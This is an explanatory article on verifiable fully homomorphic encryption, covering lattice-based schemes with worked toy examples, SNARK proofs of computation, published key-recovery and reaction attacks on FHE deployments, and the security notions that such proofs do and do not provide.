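# Verifiable fully homomorphic encryption: what it proves, what it costs, and whether it can certify computations on private data

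## How can a computer work on data it cannot read, and how can it prove what it did?

Verifiable fully homomorphic encryption lets a user run a computation on someone else's computer without revealing the data to it or having to trust its answer. It combines two cryptographic tools. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data, or ciphertexts, and obtain an encrypted result without holding the secret key. A proof of computation is a short piece of data showing that a given program, run on given inputs, produced a given output. Checking the proof takes far less work than running the program again.

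*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes a demonstration of HEIR, a Google compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that operates on encrypted data. The demonstration encrypts 82 numbers about a card payment, runs a small fraud-detection network on the ciphertext, and decrypts two scores, one for fraud and one for no fraud. If a bank did this with a cloud company, the bank would be both the *data owner*, who supplies the private data, and the *key holder*, who can decrypt. The cloud company would be the *server*, who computes. Unless someone broke the cryptography, the server would learn nothing about the payment, the scores or any value in between. The demonstration has no *verifier*, the party who checks that the server ran the agreed network. The bank could take on that role, or a regulator could do so without holding a key or seeing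 the payments.

### Computing on ciphertexts

The idea of computing on encrypted data dates from 1978. The RSA cipher, then new, allows one such operation, since multiplying two RSA ciphertexts gives an encryption of the product. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested that a cipher allowing every operation would let an untrusted server store a user's encrypted data and still process queries about it. Nobody had a workable construction until Gentry (2009) gave one in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*.

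Gentry's definition takes the three algorithms of any public-key cipher (key generation, encryption and decryption) and adds a fourth, Evaluate, which takes a circuit and some ciphertexts and returns a new ciphertext. A circuit here is a program written as a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Over single bits, addition is XOR and multiplication is AND, and those gates suffice for any computation, although a server that cannot see the data cannot choose between two branches of a program and has to compute both. The scheme is correct if decrypting the output of Evaluate gives the same result as running the circuit on the plain data. Gentry also requires that ciphertext length and decryption time stay bounded however large the circuit is. Otherwise, Evaluate could return the circuit and the untouched ciphertexts, and the decryption algorithm would have to run the circuit itself.

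In the schemes now in use, a ciphertext is a pair (a, b) that satisfies one equation, which Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, develops at length:

b − a·s = Δ·m + e (mod q)

Here s is the secret key, the message m is a whole number modulo t, and q is a modulus much larger than t. Multiplying m by Δ = q/t moves the message into the high digits of the number. The error e, or noise, is small and sits in the low digits. The encryptor picks a and e at random and solves for b. The key holder decrypts by computing the left-hand side, known as the phase, and rounding it to the nearest multiple of Δ. Rounding removes the noise as long as |e| < Δ/2.

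A toy example, with numbers far too small to be secure, illustrates all of this and can be checked on a pocket calculator. It uses q = 256 and messages modulo 4, so Δ = 64, and the secret is s = 3. The pair (51, 219) encrypts 1 with an error of 2, and (100, 171) encrypts 2 with an error of −1. To add the messages, the server adds the pairs entry by entry, modulo 256.

| Ciphertext | Phase b − 3a (mod 256) | Nearest multiple of 64 | Decrypts to |
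|---|---|---|---|
| (51, 219) | 66 | 64 | 1 |
| (100, 171) | 127 | 128 | 2 |
| Their sum, (151, 134) | 193 | 192 | 3 |
| Seventeen copies of (51, 219), summed: (99, 139) | 98 | 128 | 2, though 17 modulo 4 is 1 |

The server needed neither the key nor the messages to get the 3. The last row shows that errors add up along with messages. Seventeen errors of 2 make 34, which is more than Δ/2 = 32, so the phase is closer to the wrong multiple of Δ and decryption returns a wrong answer with no warning.

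The scheme's security depends on the noise e. Without it, every ciphertext of a known message would be an exact linear equation in s, and anyone who collected enough of them could solve for the key with ordinary algebra. With e, every equation is off by a small unknown amount, and elimination makes these errors too large to recover s. Finding s is then the learning-with-errors problem (LWE). Most practical schemes rely on the presumed hardness of its polynomial version, ring-LWE, in which a, b, s, m and e are all polynomials and Xⁿ counts as −1. An attacker could break the toy example by trying all 256 possible secrets, but a real secret has thousands of coefficients. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data* (Fiore, 2024) gives about 8,000 coefficients for a modulus of about 256 bits, which makes a single ciphertext roughly half a megabyte.

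Multiplication takes more steps. The product of two phases contains the product of the messages, but it carries the factor Δ twice over, and that does not fit under the old modulus. In the BFV scheme, the server therefore first reinterprets the numbers modulo q·Δ, which in the toy is 16,384. Multiplying out (b₁ − a₁·s)(b₂ − a₂·s) then gives three numbers instead of two:

- b₁·b₂ = 4,681
- a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ = 14,237
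- a₁·a₂ = 5,100

With the secret 3, the phase of this triple is 4,681 − 14,237·3 + 5,100·9, which is 7,870 modulo 16,384. Dividing by 64 to remove the surplus Δ gives just under 123. The nearest multiple of 64 is 128, so the message is 2, which is the correct product of 1 and 2. The errors in the two factors were 2 and −1, and the error in the product is about −5. The error grows much faster in full-sized schemes, because each multiplication scales it by a factor that depends on the number of coefficients and on t. These factors compound when one multiplication feeds the next, so designers worry more about a circuit's depth, the longest chain of multiplications in it, than about its number of gates.

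Another drawback of the triple is that decrypting it takes s² as well as s, and the next multiplication would bring in higher powers. *Relinearisation* turns the triple back into a pair. The key holder publishes encryptions of s² as part of the *evaluation key*, public material that the server needs for multiplication but cannot use to decrypt. The server multiplies the third number by these encryptions and adds the results to the other two. Multiplying a ciphertext by a large number would also multiply its error by that number, so the server first splits the third number into small digits and uses a separate encryption of s² for each digit position.

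Key switching uses the same method, with an encryption of the old key under a new one, to move a ciphertext from one key to another. Modulus switching shrinks every number in a ciphertext in proportion. Halving (51, 219) and rounding gives (26, 110) modulo 128, and Δ becomes 32. The phase is 110 − 78 = 32, so the message is still 1. Rescaling, the division by Δ after a multiplication, is nearly the same operation. *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi, 2023) groups such steps as ciphertext maintenance operations, which limit the noise or its growth without changing the encrypted data. They matter more later, because rounding is awkward to prove.

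Maintenance slows the growth of the noise but never resets it. One answer is to fix the circuit in advance and choose q large enough for its whole depth, which is FHE in *levelled* mode. The other is *bootstrapping*, Gentry's breakthrough. Decrypting a noisy ciphertext would remove the error, because the rounding step discards it. Gentry's idea was to have the server perform that decryption under encryption. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key, and the server evaluates the decryption circuit on the encrypted key and the noisy ciphertext, which it treats as known data. The result is a new encryption of the same message, containing only the error added by this evaluation.

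Bootstrapping works if the scheme can evaluate its own decryption circuit and at least one more gate. Without that extra gate, the server could reduce the noise but never advance the computation. Publishing an encryption of a key under that same key also requires an additional assumption, that the scheme stays secure when it encrypts data that depend on the key. Gentry could avoid this assumption by using a chain of different keys, each encrypted under the next, but the chain then limits the depth of the computation. According to Kun, bootstrapping is still the slowest part of FHE, although *TUTTI* (2026) performs one form of it in under 3 milliseconds on a CPU.

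### Three families of schemes

Later researchers kept Gentry's plan but replaced most of the techniques he used to carry it out. Their schemes fall into three families, mostly named with their inventors' initials.

| Family | What it encrypts | What the phase contains | Usual treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGV and BFV | Exact integers modulo t, many to a ciphertext | BFV: Δ·m + e. BGV: m + t·e | Parameters large enough for the planned depth |
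| CKKS | Approximate real or complex numbers, many to a ciphertext | Δ·m + e, and e stays in the answer | Rescaling after each multiplication; bootstrapping when the modulus runs out |
| TFHE and FHEW | Single bits or small integers | Δ·m + e | Frequent, fast bootstrapping |

BGV and BFV both return exact integers and differ mainly in where they keep the noise. BFV puts the message in the high digits, above the noise, as in the toy example. BGV multiplies the noise by t, so the key holder recovers the message as the remainder after division by t.

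CKKS drops the final rounding. Decryption gives m + e/Δ, so the noise remains as a small error, like the rounding error in a computer's decimal arithmetic. Machine learning tolerates such errors well, and *PixCrypt* (2026) attributes the scheme's popularity in private machine learning to its approximate arithmetic. The fraud detector in Kun's demonstration runs on CKKS and loses about 2 bits of precision by the end. Because the results are approximate, a verifier needs a definition of which ones count as correct.

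In both of these families, a ciphertext has thousands of slots, each holding its own number, and one addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. Moving a number from one slot to another takes a separate, slow operation called a rotation, which requires key switching. These schemes are therefore less suited to programs that mix their data freely than to programs that do the same thing to every entry of a long vector.

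TFHE, and FHEW before it, work on small values and bootstrap constantly. To bootstrap in TFHE, the server writes a lookup table as the coefficients of a polynomial and multiplies that polynomial by a power of X, which shifts the coefficients until the entry at the position given by the phase comes first. The server never learns the phase, because it builds the shift in steps from encrypted pieces of the secret key and cannot tell at any step whether the coefficients moved. Each message fills a run of neighbouring entries in the table, so phases of 64 and 66 give the same result and the old error drops out. The server then extracts the first coefficient as a fresh ciphertext. Coefficients shifted past the end of the polynomial change sign, so in the basic version Ko describes, the application can use only half of the possible messages.

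The table can hold f(m) instead of m. The server then applies the function f and reduces the noise in the ciphertext in one operation, called *programmable bootstrapping*. If the values are small, the server can use these table lookups for comparisons and the non-linear steps of a neural network, which are awkward to express as sums and products.

### Proving a computation

In the toy sum, the key holder decrypts (151, 134) and reads 3. If the server added 64 to the second entry and returned (151, 198), the key holder would read 0 and could not tell from the ciphertext that anything had changed. Work on FHE usually assumes that the server won't do this. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026), for example, assumes a semi-honest server, meaning one that is curious about the data but follows the protocol. A proof of computation replaces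 this assumption with a check.

The server produces the proof, so it is called the *prover*. The claim has the form y = f(x, w), where f is the program, x and y are values the verifier can see, and w, the *witness*, is everything else that went into the computation and may stay secret. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim always passes the check. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover cannot get a false claim accepted, except with negligible probability. A proof has *zero knowledge* if the verifier learns from it only that the claim is true.

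In verifiable FHE, encryption already hides the data owner's inputs, so zero knowledge mostly protects the server's own data. In the bank's case, that might be the weights of the fraud model, which are the numbers set by training and which the cloud company regards as its property. To let the verifier check that the server used the same hidden weights on Tuesday as on Monday, the server can publish a *commitment*, which is a short value that reveals nothing about the weights but prevents the server from finding other weights that match it. The server can make one simply by hashing the weights together with a long random string. Each proof then refers to the commitment and shows that the output came from the agreed network with the committed weights.

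The most useful proofs for this purpose are SNARKs, succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge. They are non-interactive because the prover sends a single message, which the verifier can check at any time. "Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must possess a witness, the hidden part of the computation, and not just show that one exists. Under Fiore's definition of "succinct", the checking time can grow with the length of the public values but only with the logarithm of the length of the witness, so doubling the witness adds little to the checking time.

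To prove a long computation with a short string, the prover first turns the program into equations. For example, to prove the claim "I know a number w for which w³ + 2w = 33", the prover names each intermediate result and writes the program as three multiplications: w·w = u, u·w = v, and (v + 2w)·1 = 33. The secret solution is w = 3, u = 9, v = 27. A real program yields millions of such equations. Additions require almost no extra work because the prover can include them in the factors of a multiplication. Comparisons and rounding require much more, because the prover has to split a number into bits and show that each bit c satisfies c·(c − 1) = 0, which means c is either 0 or 1.

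A verifier who checked every equation would save nothing and would see the secret. The prover therefore packs all the equations into a single statement about polynomials. List the left factors of the three multiplications (3, 9, 33), the right factors (3, 3, 1) and the results (9, 27, 33), and draw a polynomial through each list at the points X = 1, 2 and 3:

- L(X) = 9X² − 21X + 15
- R(X) = −X² + 3X + 1
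- O(X) = −6X² + 36X − 21

All three equations hold exactly when L·R − O is zero at 1, 2 and 3, that is, when Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3) divides it. Here it does, and the quotient is H(X) = −9X − 6. The verifier can test the identity L·R − O = H·Z at one random point. At X = 10, the left side is 705·(−69) + 261 and the right side is (−96)·504, and both equal −48,384.

Suppose the prover had lied about any of the multiplications. Then Z would not divide L·R − O, and whatever H the prover offered, the two sides would be different polynomials of degree four at most. Two such polynomials agree at no more than four points. SNARKs do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, often one of about 250 bits. Even with a million equations, a random point then misses a lie with a probability below 1 in 2²⁰⁰. One check has taken the place of a million. (A further check of a similar kind confirms that the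 prover used the same w wherever w occurs.)

The test is worthless if the prover knows the point beforehand, since it could then choose polynomials that happen to agree there. So the prover must commit to its polynomials before it learns the point. It then reveals their values at that point, with evidence that the values match the commitments. To avoid exchanging messages with the verifier, the prover hashes the commitments and derives the point from the hash, which it cannot control. The proof consists of commitments and values, and its length depends little or not at all on the number of equations. Adding random terms to the polynomials makes the proof zero-knowledge. The prover's work still grows with the computation, because it has to build polynomials as long as the computation.

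*Pinocchio* (Parno, Howell and colleagues, 2013) was an early system of this kind that came close to practical use, and it included a compiler for C programs. Its verification key is public, so anyone can check a proof, which is called *public verification*. Other systems use *designated verification*, in which checking a proof requires a secret, so the proof is useful only to someone who holds that secret.

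### Putting the two together

Researchers sought to combine both properties soon after FHE appeared. A few months after Gentry's paper, *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (Gennaro, Gentry and Parno, 2009; conference version 2010) presented a protocol for weak clients who outsource work to untrusted machines. It builds on the garbled circuit, which Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s. The client gives every wire of a circuit two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and scrambles the gates so that a worker who holds the labels for one input can derive only the labels of the correct output. An output label also serves as a proof, since the worker could not have guessed the label of the opposite value. However, a garbled circuit is safe for only one input, because a worker with the labels for two inputs could mix them. Gennaro and colleagues solved this by having the client encrypt the labels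 with FHE, under a fresh key for each input, and having the worker evaluate the garbled circuit under that encryption. The client can then reuse the circuit, and the worker learns neither the input nor the output. Preparing the circuit takes the client about as much work as computing the function once. After that, checking an answer takes time proportional to the length of the output.

This protocol needs FHE even for the integrity of the answer, and it makes the worker run a scrambled circuit under encryption, which is a great deal of machinery per gate. Fiore, Gennaro and Pastro (2014), in *Efficiently Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, took a more modular route: FHE for the secrecy, and a separate proof system, which need not hide anything, for the integrity. With a SNARK in that second place, the server evaluates the agreed function F on the input ciphertext, keeps all the intermediate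 ciphertexts as its witness, and proves the claim

ct_out = Eval(ek, F, ct_in)

where ek is the evaluation key. Every item in this equation is either public or already encrypted, so the regulator in the bank example could check the proof without ever holding a key.

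## What can a dishonest server do if nobody checks its work?

FHE ciphertexts are *malleable*, which means anyone can turn one into a valid ciphertext of a related message without the key. Designers of ordinary ciphers treat malleability as a defect and attach a tag that exposes any change. FHE needs malleability, because every homomorphic addition changes ciphertexts in this way.

The server that added 64 to the toy sum changed the answer without needing to know what it was. A server can also replace the answer. The pair (0, 64) has a phase of 64 whatever the secret is, so it decrypts to 1 under every key. A careful client would notice the zero, but the server can disguise the pair by adding an encryption of 0, which it can make with the public key. In the bank example, the cloud company could report "no fraud" for every payment, or save money by running a smaller network than the agreed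 one, and the bank could not tell from the ciphertexts.

A server that nobody checks can also use the right ciphertexts to work out the secret key, and then read everything the data owner has encrypted under it.

### From a reaction to the key

Suppose first that the server can get any ciphertext decrypted and see the result. In the toy scheme, it submits (192, 0), where 192 is −64 modulo 256. The phase is −192·3 = −576, which is 192 modulo 256 and decrypts to 3, the secret key. This works because the phase of this pair is always 64·s, so decryption returns s as if it were the message. In a full-sized scheme, s is a polynomial whose coefficients are usually −1, 0 or 1, and a single decryption can return all of them. Viand and colleagues describe an attack of this type by Chenal and Tang on an early FHE scheme. They add that a server may not need to craft a ciphertext, since the evaluation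 key already contains encryptions of s² that a client cannot distinguish from ordinary ciphertexts.

Few clients would send decrypted results back to the server, but many react to them in ways the server can observe. If a score falls outside its expected range, the client's software may request the computation again, report an error or stop. A *reaction attack* uses such yes-or-no signals to recover the key. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique back to Bleichenbacher's work on ordinary public-key encryption.

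Take the toy ciphertext (51, 219), and suppose the server knows that it encrypts 1. The server adds d to the second entry and watches whether the key holder still behaves as if the answer were 1. The phase is now 66 + d, which rounds to 64 until it reaches 96, halfway to the next multiple. The result therefore flips at d = 30. Without any error it would have flipped at 32, so the error is 2. The server now knows every term of the ciphertext equation except s:

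219 − 51·s = 64 + 2 (mod 256), so 51·s = 153 (mod 256)

Dividing by 51, which works here because 51 is odd, gives s = 3. The server can find the flip in six queries by halving the range of possible shifts with each one. In a ring-LWE scheme, every coefficient has its own error, so the server repeats the search on one coefficient after another until it has as many linear equations as the key has unknowns.

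According to Bian and colleagues, earlier attacks on TFHE and BGV also keep *a* fixed and vary *b*. This leaves a long run of ciphertexts with the same first entry, which a client could find in its logs.

### What "secure" means for FHE

Cryptographers define security through a game. In the basic version, *IND-CPA* (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack), an attacker who holds all the public keys chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, called the challenge. The attacker then has to guess which message it contains. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. Stronger notions also let the attacker have some ciphertexts decrypted.

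| Notion | What the attacker may have decrypted | Can FHE meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA | Nothing | Yes, under the usual lattice assumptions |
| IND-CPA-D | Honest encryptions and honest computations on them, if the attacker should already know the answer | Not plain CKKS; exact schemes only if decryption errors are rare enough |
| IND-CCA1 | Any ciphertext, but only before the challenge | Not the basic practical schemes; special constructions can |
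| IND-CCA2 | Any ciphertext except the challenge, at any time | No |

FHE cannot meet IND-CCA2, the usual standard for ordinary encryption, because an attacker can add an encryption of 0 to the challenge ciphertext. The sum is a different ciphertext of the same message. IND-CCA2 lets the attacker request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge, so the attacker can have the sum decrypted and learn the message.

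In *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, Brzuska, Canard and colleagues call BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE "trivially" insecure under IND-CCA1, and the query (192, 0) illustrates why. Manulis and Nguyen (2024), in *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, showed that a scheme with a public bootstrapping key can be IND-CCA1 secure, using a construction described below. Researchers had long believed this was impossible because an attacker could ask for the bootstrapping key's decryption and obtain the secret key. Yang, Yu and Susilo have since presented another approach in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE*.

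Even IND-CCA1 security would not rule out reaction attacks. It covers only attackers who stop requesting decryptions once they receive the challenge ciphertext, but a real client keeps reacting to ciphertexts after that point. Loftus and colleagues, cited by Bian and colleagues, found an IND-CCA1-secure scheme that an attacker could still break by asking only whether ciphertexts were valid.

### Attacks in which everyone follows the protocol

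*On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) introduced IND-CPA-D and used it to expose a weakness in CKKS. CKKS omits the final rounding, and without it (51, 219) decrypts to 66/64, or 1.03125. Anyone who sees both this number and the ciphertext can multiply the number by 64 to get 219 − 51·s = 66. One honest decryption therefore reveals the same equation as the reaction attack.

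Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries of the time. They recovered keys in seconds from computations of means, variances and approximations of the logistic and exponential functions. The original security proof for CKKS was correct, but it covered IND-CPA, where the attacker never sees a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio give the example of a service that pools encrypted records from several hospitals. An investigator who receives one legitimate statistic could compute the key and decrypt every hospital's records. The attack does not work if the key holder keeps the decrypted results private. For systems that share results, OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes two countermeasures, extra Gaussian noise and rounding.

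In 2024, *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, by Cheon, Choe and colleagues, showed that exact schemes can be vulnerable if decryption sometimes goes wrong. Li and Micciancio had believed these schemes were immune because an attacker who knows the inputs and the function can already compute the answer, so seeing it decrypted would reveal nothing new. Libraries commonly accept a small failure rate in return for speed, and they choose their parameters by assuming that the errors in different ciphertexts are independent. The failure rate was about 2⁻⁴⁰ per bootstrapping in the TFHE-rs library and about 2⁻¹⁷ in a compiler built on it.

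Their attack on BFV adds an encryption of 0 to itself many times, so every copy has the same error. In the toy scheme, (51, 155) encrypts 0 with an error of 2. Sixty-four copies sum to (192, 192), whose phase is 128, so the key holder reads 2 instead of 0. That 2 is the original error, moved into the message's place by the additions, and it again gives the attacker a linear equation in s. Cheon and colleagues broke the default BFV implementation in the OpenFHE library this way. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, independently found key-recovery attacks that apply to BFV, BGV and TFHE.

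TFHE is harder to attack in practice, because the attacker has to wait for a bootstrapping to fail by chance. Cheon and colleagues recovered a whole key from 256 failures, but they had to simulate them because, by their estimate, a single failure would take about 300 years on one processor thread at the default settings. Lowering the failure rate makes the wait longer but slows computation somewhat. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* discusses this trade-off. A low failure rate does not protect every variant, however. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025), in *IND-CPA-D of Relaxed Functional Bootstrapping*, attacked a much faster form of bootstrapping and recovered keys within ten minutes even when the failure rate was negligible. They also found a fix that adds almost no overhead.

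### The October 2026 attack on CKKS

The reaction attack in the toy example relies on finding the exact point at which rounding flips, and CKKS has no such point. Bian and colleagues found a different signal in deployments where the client decrypts whatever the server returns, checks that the values lie in an admissible range, and then behaves in a way that reveals whether the check passed. The server also needs rotation keys that let it move the coefficients of an encrypted polynomial into slots. Clients usually publish these keys if the work includes CKKS bootstrapping.

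The attack starts from the public key, a pair (a, b) with b = a·s + e. The server subtracts Δ from a, which makes the phase Δ·s + e. This is the (192, 0) trick in disguise, since the secret key has become the message. The server then does the following:

1. It uses the rotation keys to put each coefficient of s into a slot of its own.
2. It multiplies the slots by a list that has 4 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The chosen slot now holds 4, 0 or −4, depending on whether the coefficient is 1, 0 or −1.
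3. It sends the result to the client. If the client accepts only values between −1 and 1, it rejects the result exactly when the coefficient is not zero.
4. For each non-zero coefficient, it subtracts 4 from the slot and sends a second query. The slot holds 0 if the coefficient is 1 and −8 if it is −1, so the client's reaction gives the sign.

Recovering a key with N coefficients takes at most 2N queries. The usual random keys, in which two-thirds of the coefficients are non-zero, took an average of 6,832 queries for N = 4,096 and about 109,000 for N = 65,536. Each reaction yields one bit, and such a key contains about 1.585 bits per coefficient, so an attack that uses only the reactions could reduce the number of queries by at most about 5%. Some deployments use sparse keys, which have very few non-zero coefficients. These take far fewer queries because the server can test many slots at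 once. A key with 128 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536 took 1,801 queries. The server then works out the signs from the public key by solving a small lattice problem.

Bian and colleagues recovered the key in every trial with the Lattigo library, in 30 seconds for the smallest keys and about 142 minutes for large ones. In these trials, a program acted as the client and answered every query. A real client would have reason to be suspicious, since about three in five results would fail its check during an attack on an ordinary key. But it would see no pattern in the ciphertexts, because the server adds a fresh encryption of 0 to each query. The server can also add the query to an honestly computed result, so that the client receives a correct answer whenever the tested coefficient is zero.

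Their first recommendation is to give the same outward response whether or not the check fails. If that is impossible, the client should limit and monitor the rejections for each key. Extra noise, the standard protection for shared CKKS results, does not help here because hiding a value of 4 would take noise of about 3, and honest values are at most 1. They think verifiable FHE would stop the attack but is too slow for most practical deployments. A uniform response adds little overhead, but it is hard to maintain when the client needs to request a failed computation again. They leave a safe way of doing so as an open problem.

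### Which attacks does a proof stop?

Suppose the server must attach a proof that its output is the agreed function F applied to the agreed input ciphertexts, and the key holder checks the proof before decrypting. The server can no longer substitute (0, 64), shift a result to look for the flip, or send the CKKS queries above, because none of these is the output of F on those inputs. The server may still see the key holder reject a proof. But if the proof is publicly verifiable, the check does not use the decryption key, so the server could have predicted the rejection and learns nothing from it.

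A proof of correct computation does not prevent IND-CPA-D attacks, because the server performs every step in them honestly and could prove it. A key holder who shares CKKS results still has to add noise to them, and exact schemes still need parameters that make the probability of decryption failure negligible.

A proof of correct evaluation also doesn't protect against malformed inputs. Viand and colleagues claimed that FHE combined with such a proof is IND-CCA1-secure. Manulis and Nguyen refuted this by pointing out that an attacker can compute correctly on a malformed ciphertext. In the toy scheme, the server could take (192, 0), apply the identity function, and prove that it did so correctly. The key holder would accept the proof, and decrypting the result would reveal the secret key.

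A dishonest server can also exploit a computation that uses private inputs of its own. Viand and colleagues describe a neural-network layer that multiplies the client's data by weights w₁ and adds a bias w₂. If the server sets w₁ to zero, the output is w₂ whatever the client sent, and the server can choose w₂ to cause a decryption failure.

Manulis and Nguyen propose *vCCA*, security against verified chosen-ciphertext attack. It requires a way to extract, from any valid output, the function and original ciphertexts that produced it. The attacker may then have anything decrypted, even after the challenge, except results that would reveal which message the challenge encrypts. vCCA is strictly stronger than IND-CCA1 and strictly weaker than IND-CCA2, which homomorphic encryption cannot achieve. To achieve vCCA, the data owner seals each new ciphertext, for example with a signature, and the server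 uses a SNARK to prove that it evaluated the function correctly and knows properly sealed inputs. The key holder would refuse to decrypt the pair (192, 0) or the bootstrapping key because neither has a seal. The old argument against bootstrapping schemes fails because the attacker can no longer have the bootstrapping key decrypted.

This protection requires the server to prove the check of the seals as well as the computation. Walter points out in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* that the construction also needs a kind of SNARK that most practical systems do not provide. Approximate schemes need a further guarantee, because vCCA does not imply IND-CPA-D for them. Brzuska and colleagues proved this and defined a combined notion, vCCA-D, that covers both.

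Walter's own proposal, also from 2024, is for clients who encrypt all the inputs themselves and know which function they asked for. Such a client can record both and check the proof against that record. The server cannot use (192, 0) as an input, because it is not in the record. Walter calls this *semi-active security*, or IND-SA, and proves that an IND-CPA-secure exact scheme with any sound succinct proof achieves it. If the proof is valid, the decrypted result must be F of the recorded inputs. An attacker who chose those inputs could have computed that result alone, so seeing it reveals nothing new. Li and Micciancio reasoned the same way about exact schemes, and both arguments hold only if decryption practically never fails. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Efficient Public Verification* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a publicly verifiable version of FHEW that meets Walter's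 definition.

The bank encrypts its own payments, so it could keep the record that IND-SA requires. But IND-SA covers only exact schemes, and the fraud detector in Kun's demonstration runs on CKKS, which is approximate. IND-SA also assumes that the client knows the whole function, whereas the cloud company wants to keep its weights secret. The proof would therefore have to show that the hidden weights are well formed and small enough not to cause a decryption failure.

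## What exactly does the proof establish, and what does it leave open?

The claim ct_out = Eval(ek, F, ct_in) fits a server that contributes nothing of its own. The cloud company in the bank example contributes its weights, so the full claim is longer. Given the public values f, ek, ct_in, ct_out and C, the server proves that it knows a w and an r for which

ct_out = Eval(ek, f, ct_in, w), C = Com(w, r), and w lies in W.

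- f is the agreed program, written as a public circuit. For a neural network, it fixes the layers and their order but not the weights.
- ek is the evaluation key, and ct_in and ct_out are the input and output ciphertexts.
- w is the server's private input, such as the weights. The server uses it unencrypted. Knabenhans (2022), in *Practical Integrity Protection for Private Computations*, gives such plain inputs their own place in Eval because combining a ciphertext with a plain number is much faster than combining two ciphertexts.
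- C is the commitment to w, and r is the random string that went into it.
- W is the set of permitted inputs, for example all weights between −8 and 8.

In the toy scheme, let f multiply the client's message by one hidden weight, which is 3 here. The client sends (100, 171), which encrypts 2, and the server returns (44, 1). The server then proves that it knows a permitted weight w that matches C and satisfies w·(100, 171) = (44, 1) modulo 256.

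The proof must show that the server *knows* w. A good commitment hides its contents so well that many values of w would fit C with some choice of r, so proving only that a suitable w exists would mean little. But the server cannot find a second value that fits, so a proof of knowledge ties it to the weights it committed to.

### From ciphertexts to answers

The claim contains no message and no secret key. It relates ciphertexts to each other, whereas a client wants to know whether the decrypted answer is right. Definitions of verifiable FHE have to connect the two, and early ones did so unevenly. According to the survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), some papers only required that nobody could forge the authentication tag on a ciphertext, while others adapted definitions from verifiable computation and left out approximate schemes. The survey treats the definitions by Viand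 and colleagues as the first general set. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) restates the main ones in simpler notation, for a client with input x:

- Correctness: if everyone is honest, ct_out decrypts to f(x).
- Completeness: the verifier accepts every honestly computed result.
- Soundness: no efficient attacker can get the verifier to accept a ct_out that decrypts to anything other than f(x), except with negligible probability.

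Viand and colleagues' soundness definition let the attacker choose the input x and obtain decryptions of any results that pass the check. Their definition also included IND-CCA1 security, which their construction turned out not to provide.

With a SNARK, soundness follows in two steps. The proof shows that ct_out came from Eval, and the correctness of the FHE scheme then implies that ct_out decrypts to f(x). The second step is conditional because FHE correctness, as Bian and colleagues state it, covers only keys from the proper setup, fresh encryptions and circuits of bounded depth. The soundness definition also assumes honest keys and honest encryption. If any of these conditions fails, the client can get a wrong answer even though the server's proof is valid.

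Viand and colleagues made their definition modular, so an application can add what it needs. For approximate schemes such as CKKS, correctness becomes ‖Dec(ct_out) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a bound on the error. But their soundness condition still requires exact equality, which an honestly computed CKKS result would fail, so that condition needs the same tolerance.

Soundness is much weaker when the server has private inputs, because the verifier learns only that *some* w exists for which ct_out decrypts to f(x, w). This guarantees nothing in the earlier example of a layer with weights w₁ and a bias w₂, since the server can set w₁ to zero and return any answer it likes. Another module, *input predicates*, makes the guarantee somewhat stronger by requiring the server to prove also that w lies in a range, such as W, or agrees with a commitment.

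### Who can check the proof

Viand and colleagues chose designated verification as their default. They reason that only the key holder gains by checking the result, since no one else can decrypt it. Designated verification suits a client who outsources its own work, but not a bank that wants to show a regulator what its supplier did. In many designated schemes, whoever holds the checking secret could also fabricate a proof that passes, so the regulator would have no reason to believe a proof that the bank forwards.

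Public verification removes that secret, but some publicly verifiable systems have another secret in their setup. Groth16, a widely used SNARK, starts from random values that someone must generate and then destroy, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Viand and colleagues suggest that the client and server generate these values jointly, so that neither knows them. This protects the client and server from each other, but they could still collude to forge proofs and deceive a regulator. The regulator should therefore either take part in the setup or require a proof system whose setup involves no secret.

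### Hiding the server's weights

Zero knowledge keeps w out of the proof, but w can also leak through the output ciphertext. In the toy example, anyone can see that 44 is 3·100 modulo 256, which reveals the weight. The server can scramble the first entry by adding a fresh encryption of 0, but the key holder can still examine the noise. The input had an error of −1. The phase of (44, 1) is 125, which is 3 below the nearest multiple of 64, so the error has tripled to −3 and the weight must be 3. The decrypted message alone would not have revealed the weight, because 1·2 and 3·2 are both 2 modulo 4.

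*Noise flooding* hides this trace. If the fresh encryption of 0 has a random error between −28 and 28, the total error stays below the limit of 32 and the message still decrypts correctly. The key holder can then distinguish a weight of 3 from a weight of 1 in only 2 cases out of 57. Real systems use far more noise and need a larger modulus to accommodate it. The server also has to prove that it added an encryption of 0, since an encryption of 1 would change the answer.

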